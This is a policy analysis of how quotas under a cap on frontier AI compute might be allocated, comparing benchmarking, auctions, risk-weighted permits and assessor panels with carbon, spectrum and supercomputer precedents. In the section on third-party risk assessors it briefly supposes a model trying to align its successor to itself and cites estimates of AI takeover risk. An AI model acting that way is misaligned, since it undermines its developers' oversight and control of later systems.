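Benchmarking sets quotas by output instead of past consumption. In the EU carbon market, the benchmark for most products reflects the average emissions of the cleanest 10 per cent of plants. Two plants that make the same amount of cement clinker therefore get the same number of permits, and the dirtier one has to buy more or cut its emissions. Grandfathering on past emissions would have given the dirtier plant more permits because it had emitted more.

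A 2026 proposal for a cap-and-trade system in AI adapts this method. A governing body would give each large company free allowances of electrical power every year, using the formula:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company runs for its customers, the benchmark is a standard amount of power per operation, and the assistance factor is a multiplier that the body sets for each company. Suppose two companies each have an output of 100, with a benchmark and assistance factor of 1, so both receive 100 allowances. If one needs only 0.8 units of power per operation, it has 20 allowances left to sell, while the other, needing 1.25 units, is 25 short. Under the proposal, allowances are free because companies might otherwise move abroad, and unequal because a company with hundreds of millions of users needs more than a start-up. The assistance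 factor is the part most open to favouritism, because the body sets it separately for each company and so regains the discretion that a formula is supposed to remove.

The proposal includes a mathematical model of how a company would respond. Running x operations leaves a performance loss of 1/x^k and costs a per operation, and the sum of the two is lowest at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b, the best choice falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and an allowance price that makes each operation four times as expensive, the company runs half as many.

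The proof therefore shows that companies use less compute when it costs more. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the solution for x; it affects only how many allowances a company buys or sells. But the model covers a single year and takes the price as given. In practice, running more operations this year would bring a company more free allowances later, which would weaken its reason to cut back.

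The proposal also differs in purpose, since it aims to save energy and help smaller companies compete rather than to pace AI development. It caps only inference, on the grounds that a cap on all compute would harm research. Larsen and Dean would do nearly the opposite, restricting capabilities research and leaving inference unrestricted. Benchmarking would be hard to apply to their kind of cap, because officials can count the operations a company runs for customers, but research has no comparable unit of output. If officials counted capability gained per chip, they would give the largest quotas to the companies advancing fastest, which a pacing policy is meant to slow down.

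### Free permits in the European carbon market

The longest large-scale test of free allocation is the EU's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005 and covers about 40 per cent of EU emissions. Companies must hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and may trade permits with one another. Proportional division has been used there too. When industry's benchmarked claims exceeded the amount available for 2013, regulators multiplied every claim by 0.9427.

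Until 2012, regulators gave power companies and heavy industry more free permits than they needed to cover their emissions, according to Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026). Power companies in most countries have had to buy theirs at auction since 2013, but manufacturers still get most of theirs free.

Even when the number of permits was about right, companies could profit from them. A steelmaker that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it has a reason to include the permit's market value in the price of steel, even if it got the permit for free. De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep (2021), in *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, estimated that 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries made between €30 billion and just over €50 billion in extra profits over those 12 years. Higher prices accounted for €26 billion to €46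 billion. Cheap foreign credits, which companies could use in place of permits, added €3 billion, and surplus permits added a net €1.6 billion. Iron and steel gained most, with €11.9 billion to €16.1 billion.

The campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned the study. The largest item depends on how much of the permit price companies passed on to customers, which is hard to measure. De Bruyn and colleagues used what they call a cautious estimate and subtracted the profits that companies lost when higher prices reduced their market share. They left out what companies spent on cutting emissions. Airlines, which had to buy permits on top of their free ones, lost about €150 million overall.

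For AI, the parallel is closest if the cap covers inference. With less capacity to serve customers, developers could charge more, and those with free quotas would keep the extra revenue. If the cap covers only research, prices might not change. The windfall would then be a protected lead, because companies with the largest free quotas could improve their models faster than rivals whose quotas kept them from catching up. The value of that lead would be harder to estimate than extra profits on steel.

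Free permits have also lasted much longer than planned. They were supposed to be transitional, but they still accounted for more than 40 per cent of permits in the third and fourth phases of the EU's system, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s Emissions Trading System* (2020). Sectors such as steel and cement were due to lose their free permits in 2034. In July 2026, under pressure from industry and several governments, the European Commission proposed extending them to 2038, as Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) reported. Companies with plans to invest in cleaner production would get 80 per cent of their permits up front and the rest after investing. Ten countries opposed parts of the plan, including these conditions. A separate proposal on benchmarks would give industry about €6 billion more in free permits between 2026 and 2030, according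 to SteelOrbis' *EC proposes extending free ETS allowances for CBAM sectors until 2038*.

It is less clear that free permits slowed industry's emissions cuts. Bruegel notes that industrial emissions fell by less than 9 per cent between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30 per cent in the energy sector. But power companies could replace coal with wind, solar and gas, while steelmakers had no equally cheap alternative. There is stronger evidence that free quotas become an asset their owners will fight to keep. A government that temporarily gave five companies free compute quotas should expect them to ask for an extension.

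### Production and flights to keep a quota

If a quota doesn't depend on what its owner does, a company can keep it forever, even after it stops needing it. Regulators therefore often tie free quotas to continued activity, which gives companies a reason to stay active when they otherwise wouldn't.

From 2013, a European plant that produced less than half its historical output received only half its free permits for the next year. It received a quarter of them if output fell below a quarter of the historical level, and none if it fell below a tenth. Branger and colleagues give the example of a clinker plant with a historical output of a million tonnes that would produce 400,000 tonnes in a weak year. By producing another 100,000 tonnes, it could keep permits worth €3.25 million. It would need €0.72 million of permits to cover the extra emissions, so it would profit from the extra production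 as long as making and disposing of the unwanted clinker cost less than €2.53 million.

Executives confirmed in interviews that companies did this by moving production between plants, exporting clinker at a discount, or putting more of it in their cement than they needed to. In the published version of the study, Branger and colleagues (2015) estimate that the thresholds led to 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker in 2012, or 5 per cent of EU output. The thresholds reduced free permits by only 4 per cent, while a rule that tied permits to output would have reduced them by 32 per cent. These figures depend on a statistical estimate of what plants would have produced without the thresholds, in a year when demand in several countries had collapsed, but the interviews are good evidence for the basic finding.

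Something similar happens with airport slots, which are permissions to take off or land at a busy airport at a particular time. Under the EU's 1993 slot regulation, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80 per cent of the time may keep it for the same season next year. If the airline falls short, the slots go into a pool for other airlines. These historic rights cost nothing to renew and are very valuable at airports such as London Heathrow, which has long had a similar rule. In 2007 British Mediterranean Airways was found to be flying an aircraft without passengers between Heathrow and Cardiff to keep its slots.

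Regulators suspended the 80 per cent rule early in the Covid-19 pandemic and later restored it at a lower threshold. In December 2021 Lufthansa's chief executive said his group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to protect its slots, even with the threshold at 50 per cent. The European Commission disputed this, pointing out that airlines could apply for exemptions. Lufthansa was lobbying for looser rules, so its figure is weaker evidence than the Cardiff flights.

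A coordinator administers the slots, rather than the airlines. EU law requires each country to make the coordinator functionally separate from "any single interested party" and to finance it in a way that guarantees its independence. The coordinator must also act neutrally and transparently. These rules prevent one dominant airline from running the system, but allow several airlines and airports to fund the coordinator together. Independence matters even though historic rights follow a formula, because the coordinator still has to decide who gets the slots in the pool and which reasons for not flying to accept.

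Suppose a compute law had the same 80 per cent rule. Developer A has a research quota of 120,000 H100-equivalents but has useful work for only 80,000 this year. To keep its full quota, it has to use 96,000. Running the extra 16,000 all year would take about 2 × 10^26 operations, roughly ten times the outside estimates for training GPT-4. A could use them to repeat an old training run with slightly different settings, or to keep training a model for months after it had stopped improving much.

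An auditor would find such a run much harder to spot than an empty aeroplane. The chips would be busy, the power bill would be real, and A could describe the work as an experiment. Researchers do repeat runs to check their results, and most experiments fail. A would also have no reason to waste the chips completely, so it would use them to test its next-best research ideas, some of which might succeed. Unlike an empty flight, which wastes fuel, an unnecessary training run could make AI more capable, which the cap is supposed to delay.

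An unused quota is therefore no problem for a pacing policy. The administering body could let it lapse at the end of the year without reducing the developer's next quota. The drawback would be that A keeps its historic share even if it falls far behind as a developer, and rivals with better uses for the chips go without them unless A can sell its quota. The cement study suggests that if the body does adjust quotas for use, it should do so gradually, because a sharp threshold gives companies just below it a strong reason to cross it.

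### Reserves for new companies

A formula based on past use gives nothing to a company with no past use, so regulators usually hold back part of the total for newcomers. In the EU carbon market, a new plant has no historical output, so it can receive free permits from a reserve based on its capacity. Under the slot regulation, newcomers get priority for half the slots in the pool. But the pool contains only new slots and those that airlines have given up or lost, so at a full airport it may contain very few.

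If the compute law held back 10 per cent of its 300,000 H100-equivalents, proportional division would give 108,000 to A, 81,000 to B, 54,000 to C and 27,000 to D. The remaining 30,000 could support ten new companies with 3,000 each. In a year, 3,000 H100s can perform about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the estimated total used to train GPT-4. That is enough for serious research but probably not enough to catch up with companies that have ten or thirty times as much.

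The administering body would have to decide what to base a newcomer's quota on. If it followed the EU and used capacity, start-ups could get larger quotas by buying more chips. Several studies that Branger and colleagues review argue that free permits for new plants subsidise investment, and one finds that they could lead to too much building in the cement industry. A flat amount for each newcomer would avoid this but encourage people to set up companies just to collect it, perhaps with money from A. Adding newcomers is also in tension with the purpose of the cap, because every new frontier developer is another company to audit and, if pacing depends on agreement, another party that has to agree.

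The rules also have to cover any part of the reserve that newcomers don't claim. If the body returns that part to the established developers at the end of the year, they gain compute whenever the body rejects an applicant. If the body lets it lapse, they gain no compute from a rejection, although they still avoid a competitor.

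## Selling quotas and letting developers trade them

A formula can give one company compute it barely needs while a rival with a better use for it goes without. Economists usually recommend selling the quotas and letting buyers resell them. A quota then consists of permits, each letting its holder run one H100-equivalent for a year.

Several AI proposals include such a market. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* would cap the compute for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold tradable permits, weighted by risk. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes the output-based formula for free allowances and would let companies resell unused allowances or save them for later years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, governments cap the production of chips and robots and auction the permits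 to build them.

### How an auction sets one price

Suppose the cap is again 300,000 H100-equivalents and developers A, B, C and D are the only bidders. Each sends the administering body a sealed list of how many permits it wants and at what price. The body accepts bids from the highest price down until it runs out of permits. Every winner pays the price of the lowest accepted bid, so economists call this a uniform-price auction. The table shows an example, with permits in thousands.

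| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bid | 80 at $20,000 | 60 at $18,000 | 50 at $16,000 | 40 at $15,000 | 230 |
| Second bid | 60 at $12,000 | 40 at $11,000 | 30 at $10,000 | 20 at $9,000 | 150 |
| Permits won | 140 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 300 |

The first bids take 230,000 permits and A's second bid takes another 60,000. Only 10,000 are left for B's second bid, so everyone pays B's price of $11,000 per permit and the government collects $3.3 billion.

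Resale lets developers adjust when their needs change unexpectedly. If a research project at C fails and 10,000 of its permits are now worth only $5,000 each to it, C can sell them to B, which would still pay up to $11,000 each. Both companies gain, and the total number of permits stays the same. At the end of the year, each developer hands in a permit for every H100-equivalent it ran and pays a penalty if it has too few.

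### The argument that trade corrects the first division

Christoph claims that trade would send scarce compute to its "highest-value uses". The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, a right will end up with whoever can get the most value from it, regardless of who owned it first. In 1972 David Montgomery proved a version of this for pollution permits, showing that trade in a competitive market meets the cap at the lowest total cost however the permits are first divided.

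Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property and explain why politicians should like it. A legislature can hand out permits to win support from particular industries without changing the total amount of pollution or the cost of reducing it. Hahn and Stavins found support for the property in some real markets but not all. Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff later tested it on a southern California market for nitrogen oxide permits and found no clear sign that receiving more free permits made plants pollute more.

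If compute permits worked the same way, A and D would still fight over the first division, because free permits are worth money, but the outcome wouldn't affect who did the research. The argument needs several premises:

- No company can move the price of permits by itself.
- Companies try to maximise profit, and trading costs little.
- Using a permit today doesn't earn a company more free permits tomorrow.
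- A permit is worth as much to society as it is to its buyer.

A government can satisfy the premise about future permits by selling all of them, or by fixing free quotas in advance. It has less control over trading costs. Permits are standard items and the few buyers know one another, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers can do frontier training runs only once or twice a year. A developer about to start one might need tens of thousands of extra permits at once. Its order would reveal its plans to rivals, who would also be the main sellers and could raise their prices.

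### Too few buyers for a competitive price

In *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, Hahn and Stavins name market power as an obvious way for the independence property to fail. Hahn had worked out the effect in 1984 for a market with one large company and many small ones. If the large company starts with too few permits, it doesn't buy enough, because each extra purchase raises the price of all the permits it buys. If it starts with too many, it doesn't sell enough, because each extra sale lowers the price of all the permits it sells. Trade reaches the efficient result only if the company starts with exactly the number of permits it should end up with.

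Suppose that when A already has x thousand permits, one more is worth 30 − x/10 thousand dollars to it, and that the same formula applies to the other developers combined. The efficient division gives each side 150,000 permits at a price of $15,000 per permit. If A takes account of its effect on the price and the others don't, the results are as follows, with permits in thousands.

| Permits A starts with | 0 | 120 | 150 | 300 |
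|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits A ends with | 100 | 140 | 150 | 200 |
| Price | $10,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

If A starts with all 300,000, it keeps 200,000, although the last ones are worth only $10,000 each to A and $20,000 to its rivals. The lost value is $250 million a year, less than 4 per cent of the compute's potential total value. If A starts with 120,000, the loss is only $10 million. This kind of market power therefore seems tolerable when the first division is roughly right. The loss could be larger with real developers, because B, C and D would also be big enough to influence the price. Bornstein and Bedi describe the AI industry as an oligopoly, but their model can't capture any of these effects because it fixes the permit price.

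A large bidder can also lower the price at the auction itself. Suppose A cuts its second bid from 60,000 permits to 20,000. The body then has enough permits left to fill all of B's second bid and 10,000 permits of C's, and the price falls to $10,000. A ends up with 100,000 permits instead of 140,000, but its profit (what the permits are worth to it minus what it pays) rises from $780 million to $840 million. The government loses $300 million in revenue, and 40,000 permits go to companies that value them less than A does.

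Bidders can cooperate without meeting. In a German spectrum auction in 1999, each new bid had to beat the last by at least 10 per cent. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five of the ten blocks and 20 million on the other five. Since 18.18 million plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20 million, its rival T-Mobile could read this as an offer to split the blocks equally at 20 million. T-Mobile bid 20 million on the cheaper five, and the auction ended. Sealed bids would prevent signals during an auction, but the same few AI developers would bid against each other every year or every quarter and could signal from one auction to the next.

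Companies may also manipulate permit prices to profit in another market. During California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001, the price of nitrogen oxide permits in southern California rose roughly tenfold. Charles Kolstad and Frank Wolak found evidence that some power companies used the high permit prices to justify charging more for electricity. In AI, the other market is the competition to build the best model, where permits could be worth even more.

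### Buying a permit to keep it from a rival

Suppose one more unit of compute comes up for sale. D could use it to earn 10. A could earn only 8 from it, but would also lose 4 in business if D got it. The unit is therefore worth 12 to A, so A wins it at a price just above 10, even though D would use it better.

Resale doesn't correct this, because A won't sell for less than 12 and D won't pay more than 10. If the government had given the unit to D, A could have bought it for 11 and left both companies better off. The independence property holds, since A ends up with the unit either way, but when D starts with it, trade moves it away from its best use. The 4 that A protects is money it would have lost because customers had a better or cheaper alternative, so protecting it isn't a gain for society. A rule against leaving permits unused wouldn't help, since A uses the unit, only less well than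 D would.

This strategy can become expensive. If D can buy a similar unit elsewhere, A has to buy that one too. B and C also benefit from D's weakness, but only A pays. The strategy is most likely to work when a small purchase makes a large difference. If D has 35,000 permits and needs 40,000 for a planned training run, A could stop the run by buying the last 5,000 on the market.

The US Justice Department warned of this in 2013, when it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions American radio spectrum, that a large phone company may want a licence partly to keep it from competitors. The department called the value of doing so "foreclosure value". In its 2016–17 auction, the FCC reserved some spectrum for companies that held little of the most useful kind. T-Mobile, then the smaller rival of AT&T and Verizon, bought about 45 per cent of the spectrum sold. But Verizon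 bought nothing and AT&T very little, so it is hard to tell whether T-Mobile would have bought less without the reserve.

### The developer with the most money, or the safest?

So far, the better use of a permit has meant the more profitable one, but a cap meant to reduce danger has a different aim. If D's use of the unit put 3 of expected harm on the public and A's put none, the public would do better if A had it, with a net benefit of 8 rather than 7, but the bids wouldn't reflect that harm. An auction may even favour careless developers. A company that pauses its experiments to test for danger gets fewer results from each chip, so it has less reason to bid high.

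A developer's wealth also affects how many permits it can buy. In the example, D's 40,000 permits cost it $440 million a year. Bornstein and Bedi put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so D would also need about $1.2 billion of chips. A company such as Google could pay for permits out of profits from other businesses, while a start-up would have to persuade investors. The objection that a market sends compute to the richest developer and not the safest is therefore correct, but free quotas based on past use favour the richest developers too.

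Supporters of auctions can reply that the cap causes the delay, whoever wins the permits, and that an auction gives officials fewer favours to sell. India's experience supports the second point. In 2008 its telecoms ministry issued 122 licences at prices set in 2001, on a modified first-come, first-served basis, after moving the cut-off date for applications. The Supreme Court cancelled them all in 2012 as arbitrary and told the government to hold auctions. A trial court acquitted the minister of corruption in 2017, so the case doesn't prove that anyone paid a bribe. But it shows how much an official can affect who gets a licence by moving a date when applicants don't compete on price.

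Officials still write the rules of an auction, and bidders lobby over them. Whether to use an auction also depends on how well officials could judge safety. The AI Futures Project calls the pacing measures it lists "imperfect proxies" for the goal of lowering risk. An auction doesn't improve those proxies, but it spares officials from having to decide which of five companies is the most trustworthy.

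### Holding limits and reserves for smaller bidders

The usual protection against a dominant buyer is a limit on its purchases. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market run by states in the north-eastern US, a bidder and its affiliates may buy at most a quarter of the permits in one auction. California limits both purchases at an auction and total holdings, so a company can't get around the auction limit by buying from others later. The Initiative's market monitor has regularly judged its auctions competitive. But the first one, in 2008, had 59 bidders, more than ten times the number of leading AI developers.

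With only a few bidders, a strict limit can eliminate the competition it is meant to protect. If A, B, C and D could each buy at most a quarter of the permits, each would be sure of 75,000 and have no reason to bid more than the minimum price. A 40 per cent limit would work better in the example. A would get 120,000 permits instead of 140,000, B would get 90,000, and the price would stay at $11,000. Because 20,000 permits would go to B, which bid $11,000 for them, instead of A, which bid $12,000, $20 million in value would be lost. That loss would be small if the limit kept A from buying permits to block D. But everyone would know that the limit affected only A, so A would have good reason to lobby against it and the other three to lobby for it.

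Governments have also reserved licences for newcomers, with mixed results. In 2000 the United Kingdom, which had four mobile operators, sold five licences for third-generation (3G) services and reserved one for a new company. Thirteen companies bid, and the government raised £22.5 billion. The Netherlands, which had five operators, offered five licences and reserved none. Few outsiders thought it worth bidding, and the government raised only about a quarter as much per person. Reserving a licence can therefore make the whole auction more competitive by giving outsiders a reason to bid.

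In 1996 the US communications regulator, the FCC, reserved a group of mobile licences for small companies and let them pay in instalments. The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion, failed to raise the money and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC tried to take the licences back, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that it couldn't cancel them because of unpaid debts that were part of the bankruptcy. Much of the spectrum sat unused for years. With compute, the bigger worry is that a government unable to take permits back might also be unable to lower the cap. The law behind the US acid rain programme guards against this by stating that a permit is not a property right. A compute law could include the same provision and require developers to pay in full before they receive any permits.

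### Minimum prices and saved permits

A reserve price, below which the government won't sell, limits what bidders can gain by cooperating. Switzerland set a very low reserve price for its 3G auction in 2000. After several bidders dropped out or joined forces, only four remained for four licences, and they paid about €20 per resident, compared with about €650 in the United Kingdom. A higher reserve price would have been especially useful because the bidders no longer had to compete.

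A minimum price also helps when a government has issued too many permits. From 2010 to 2012, the north-eastern carbon auctions sold permits at the minimum price of just under $2 a ton, and many permits went unsold. The states retired many of the unsold permits and later cut the cap by 45 per cent. A price that stays at the minimum is a sign that the cap is barely restricting anyone. The EU had no minimum when it issued too many permits in its first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, and the price fell almost to zero. Christoph writes that emissions covered by the system have since fallen by about 47 per cent, after regulators tightened the cap, although subsidies for renewable energy and changes in fuel prices also contributed.

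Part of the EU's problem was that companies couldn't save permits for the next period, so unused ones became worthless at the end of 2007. Southern California had the opposite problem in 2000, when demand jumped and companies had no saved permits. Carbon markets now generally allow saving, or "banking", both because it steadies the price and because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whichever year it is emitted.

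Compute is different because a pacing policy is meant to prevent sudden bursts of research. If A had 120,000 permits a year and saved half for two years, it could run 240,000 H100-equivalents in the third. It could also stockpile permits to keep rivals from buying them. For pacing, permits should expire at the end of the year, or companies should be able to save only a small share. The body could sell permits every quarter to reduce the risk of a shortage late in the year.

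The permits in *AI 2040* raise this problem in a different form because they cover building chips, not running them. A company that bought many permits in one year would keep the chips for as long as they were useful, and later auctions wouldn't redistribute them.

### Who gets the money

Auctioning permits turns the profits companies would make from free ones into public revenue. Christoph would spend it on audits, testing facilities and safety research in countries that lack them. The AI Futures Project would pay it to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that an auction with a dividend works like a tax on chips and robots combined with a basic income. An auction is harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies pay before they build. A dividend would spread the income from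 compute, but the same small group would still own the chips and so control the compute.

The size of the dividend is largely guesswork. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review of the scenario, reports a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, when the US cap would be 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. The scenario prices a permit for one robot at around $200,000, which the reviewer suspects is too low. The reviewer also expects that dividing the robot cap between the United States and China will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Governments have to agree on national caps before an auction can divide each cap among companies.

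A body that kept the revenue from selling permits, or depended on it for its budget, would also have a reason to argue for a looser cap. In the example, selling 300,000 permits raises $3.3 billion. Selling 330,000 would raise $3.63 billion, because B's second bid would still set the price at $11,000. Sending the money to the treasury or directly to citizens would remove the body's motive, though voters who received a large dividend might start asking for more permits too.

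## Quotas awarded for safety, merit or public purpose

An auction gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one that bids more. Some proposals would have someone judge which developers deserve compute, much as scientific institutions do when they allocate time on supercomputers and telescopes.

### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, included such a judgement in the permit market he described on the World Economic Forum's site in February 2026. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and signs of their capability. Independent evaluations would then inform a risk multiplier, so that a developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run than one with weak safeguards. Random audits and escalating penalties would deter cheating.

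Any compute cap treats two runs of the same size as equally dangerous, and the multiplier is meant to correct this weakness. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

Christoph gives no numbers, but in the simplest version, the number of permits a run needs would be its compute times the developer's multiplier. Suppose a run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year and permits cost $11,000 each, as in the auction example. Suppose also that developer A holds 120,000 permits.

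| Multiplier | Permits needed for the run | Cost of permits | H100-equivalents A can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80,000 | $880 million | 150,000 |
| 0.9 | 90,000 | $990 million | 133,300 |
| 1.0 | 100,000 | $1,100 million | 120,000 |
| 1.1 | 110,000 | $1,210 million | 109,100 |
| 1.2 | 120,000 | $1,320 million | 100,000 |

Lowering the multiplier from 1.00 to 0.99 would save A $11 million on this run, or let it use about 1,200 more H100-equivalents with the permits it has. That gives A a good reason to spend money on safety, as Christoph intends. But A gains just as much if it persuades the evaluators that its systems are safer than they are.

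Nobody has shown that evaluations can measure safety to within 1 per cent, or even 10. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats it as an open question which risk evaluations can be trusted. It also points out that regulators can estimate training compute before a model is developed. A new model's dangers are harder to know in advance, so the multiplier for a run would have to be based on the developer's earlier models and its plans for safeguards.

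Generous grades would also loosen the cap. If every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, 300,000 permits would cover 375,000 H100-equivalents. The regulator could prevent this by scaling everyone's permits down, but then each company's grade would affect how much the others could use. Suppose A, B, C and D hold 120,000, 90,000, 60,000 and 30,000 permits, and only A's multiplier falls to 0.8. Total use would rise to 330,000 H100-equivalents. Bringing it back to 300,000 would leave A with about 136,000 and cut B from 90,000 to about 82,000, even though B's grade hadn't changed. B would then have a strong reason to look for mistakes in A's evaluation, which could help the regulator, but also to exaggerate them.

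Christoph compares his multiplier to the risk weights in banking, where a bank must hold more capital against riskier loans. Regulators let large banks calculate many of these weights with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. It found that differences between their assessments could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 per cent to as low as 8 or as high as 12. The committee later agreed on a floor, under which the total risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard method. Christoph's evaluators would be independent, which should help, but a compute regulator could use a similar floor to limit the damage from a bad evaluation.

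### Averaging several assessors

The AI Futures Project would spread the judgement among several organisations. In the most ambitious of its August options, the government would appoint third-party assessors and give each the same access to a company's systems that an employee has. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's work over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a limit.

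The group's example limits each company's risk to roughly 1 per cent a month. The group starts from a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed for 18 months, and aims to reduce that to around 40 per cent. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months would create a combined risk of about 42 per cent, if their risks were independent. But if a slower transition took 30 months, the same limit would allow a combined risk of about 60 per cent. The group calls the limit "enormously high", noting that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

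A risk limit rewards precautions that a compute cap does not. If a company caught its model trying to align the next model to itself, the company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model until it had a fix, or by choosing a safer but less efficient design. The group considers a well-run version of this system the best of its options, because it would slow companies down most when the danger was greatest.

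The proposal doesn't turn the risk estimate into a quota, but a regulator could do so by assuming that risk rises in proportion to research compute. Suppose B uses 90,000 H100-equivalents and five equally weighted assessors put its monthly risk at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 per cent. The average is 0.84, so a limit of 1 per cent would allow B about 107,000. If the middle assessor said 2.8 instead of 0.8, B's quota would fall to 73,000. If the most worried assessor said zero instead of 1.2, it would rise to 150,000.

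Using the median would make it harder for one assessor to swing the result. B's quota would start at about 112,000, fall to 100,000 in the first case and rise to 129,000 in the second. But the median would also give little weight to a lone assessor who found a real danger the others missed.

The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press assessors to call their systems safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A poor version of the scheme could also displace rules that are harder to game. The group's other main worry is a malicious government. Using the same weights for every company stops officials from picking a harsher assessor for a company they dislike, but officials could still give more weight to organisations known to distrust that company's approach. The group also notes that METR, which already assesses several companies, made no quantitative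 estimates in its risk report, so the assessors would need to develop new methods.

### How public programmes share supercomputers

The US Department of Energy divides time on its largest supercomputers among three programmes. INCITE awards up to 60 per cent, mainly for scientific merit. Another 30 per cent goes to high-risk research that serves the department's mission, and the directors of the computing centres give out the remaining 10 per cent. Projects in the mission programme lose part of their unused time to other projects on fixed dates, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

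The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reported that INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026, asking for more than 141 million node-hours (a node is a group of processors that work as one computer), and chose 75 projects. In an earlier round, 108 proposals asked for 103.5 million node-hours, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. Historically, only the top quarter to a third of new proposals have won, and the awards committee often cuts the winners' requests to make room for more projects.

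INCITE separates the judgement of merit from the final award. According to its policies (INCITE, 2024), at least three outside experts review each proposal, and a panel in the same field rates and ranks it. Between 5 and 10 per cent of reviewers come from industry. Reviewers sign conflict-of-interest forms and do not discuss or rate proposals in which they have a conflict. Staff at the computing centres check whether the project can use the machine well, and the centres' managers then make the awards. Applicants receive the reviewers' reports but not the rankings, and an appeal can succeed only if there was an error in the process.

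The US Department of Energy also bars reviewers from taking part if they have, or appear to have, a conflict of interest, unless it makes an exception. A US National Academies selection committee published the names of recused members next to the proposals they couldn't review, so outsiders could check the recusals.

Computing time is easier to divide when there is enough for almost everyone, as in ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation. In one round in 2024, ACCESS gave 90 projects an average of 90 per cent of what they requested and had computing time left over. The owners of the machines also advise its staff and review panels. That arrangement has faced little pressure, so it provides little evidence of how a similar one would work under a tight cap.

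Frontier AI companies already have a role in a third programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which gives American researchers and teachers free computing and AI tools. According to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), at least two reviewers judge each proposal, and then a committee with a representative from every provider matches the successful ones to resources. The providers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which contribute access to their models. Researchers who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. But the companies are giving away their own services rather than dividing a total that also limits them.

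Demand for the pilot's resources has exceeded supply. Early in 2024, reviewers approved 50 projects but the pilot had resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, but its machines are small by industry standards. Michael and Middelkoop's list of its federally supported machines includes about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation. A law that capped the total supply at 300,000 H100-equivalents and set aside 1 per cent for public research would provide 3,000, more than twice as many.

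British experience suggests that review becomes slow and labour-intensive as demand grows. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at seven organisations, including the government department behind the AI Research Resource, a national service that gives researchers access to AI supercomputers. They found that manual peer review, rather than hardware, was the main obstacle to handling more requests. Operators said a review took roughly 60 to 100 person-hours, and some facilities take months to allocate time. Users also ask for more than they need, partly because usage is counted by time reserved rather than useful work done.

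Nobody measures the results well enough to tell whether reviewers choose the right projects. One director told Zachariadis and colleagues that the amount of science a project produces is poorly correlated with the computing time it receives. Their study relied on a small number of interviews and a survey with ten responses, and no British operator would release its job records on workable terms in time. A body that awarded compute for safety would have the same problem, because the absence of a disaster wouldn't prove that its grades were right.

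### What changed when Hubble's reviewers couldn't see names

Astronomers have better evidence on bias. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) receives more than 1,000 proposals a year to use the Hubble telescope and accepts about a fifth (Strolger and Natarajan, *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, 2019). Over many years, proposals led by men succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time and those led by women 18.1 per cent (Women in Astronomy, *Gender bias in guest observer programs*, 2014). Raising women's share of the review panels from 18 to 50 per cent made no noticeable difference to this gap.

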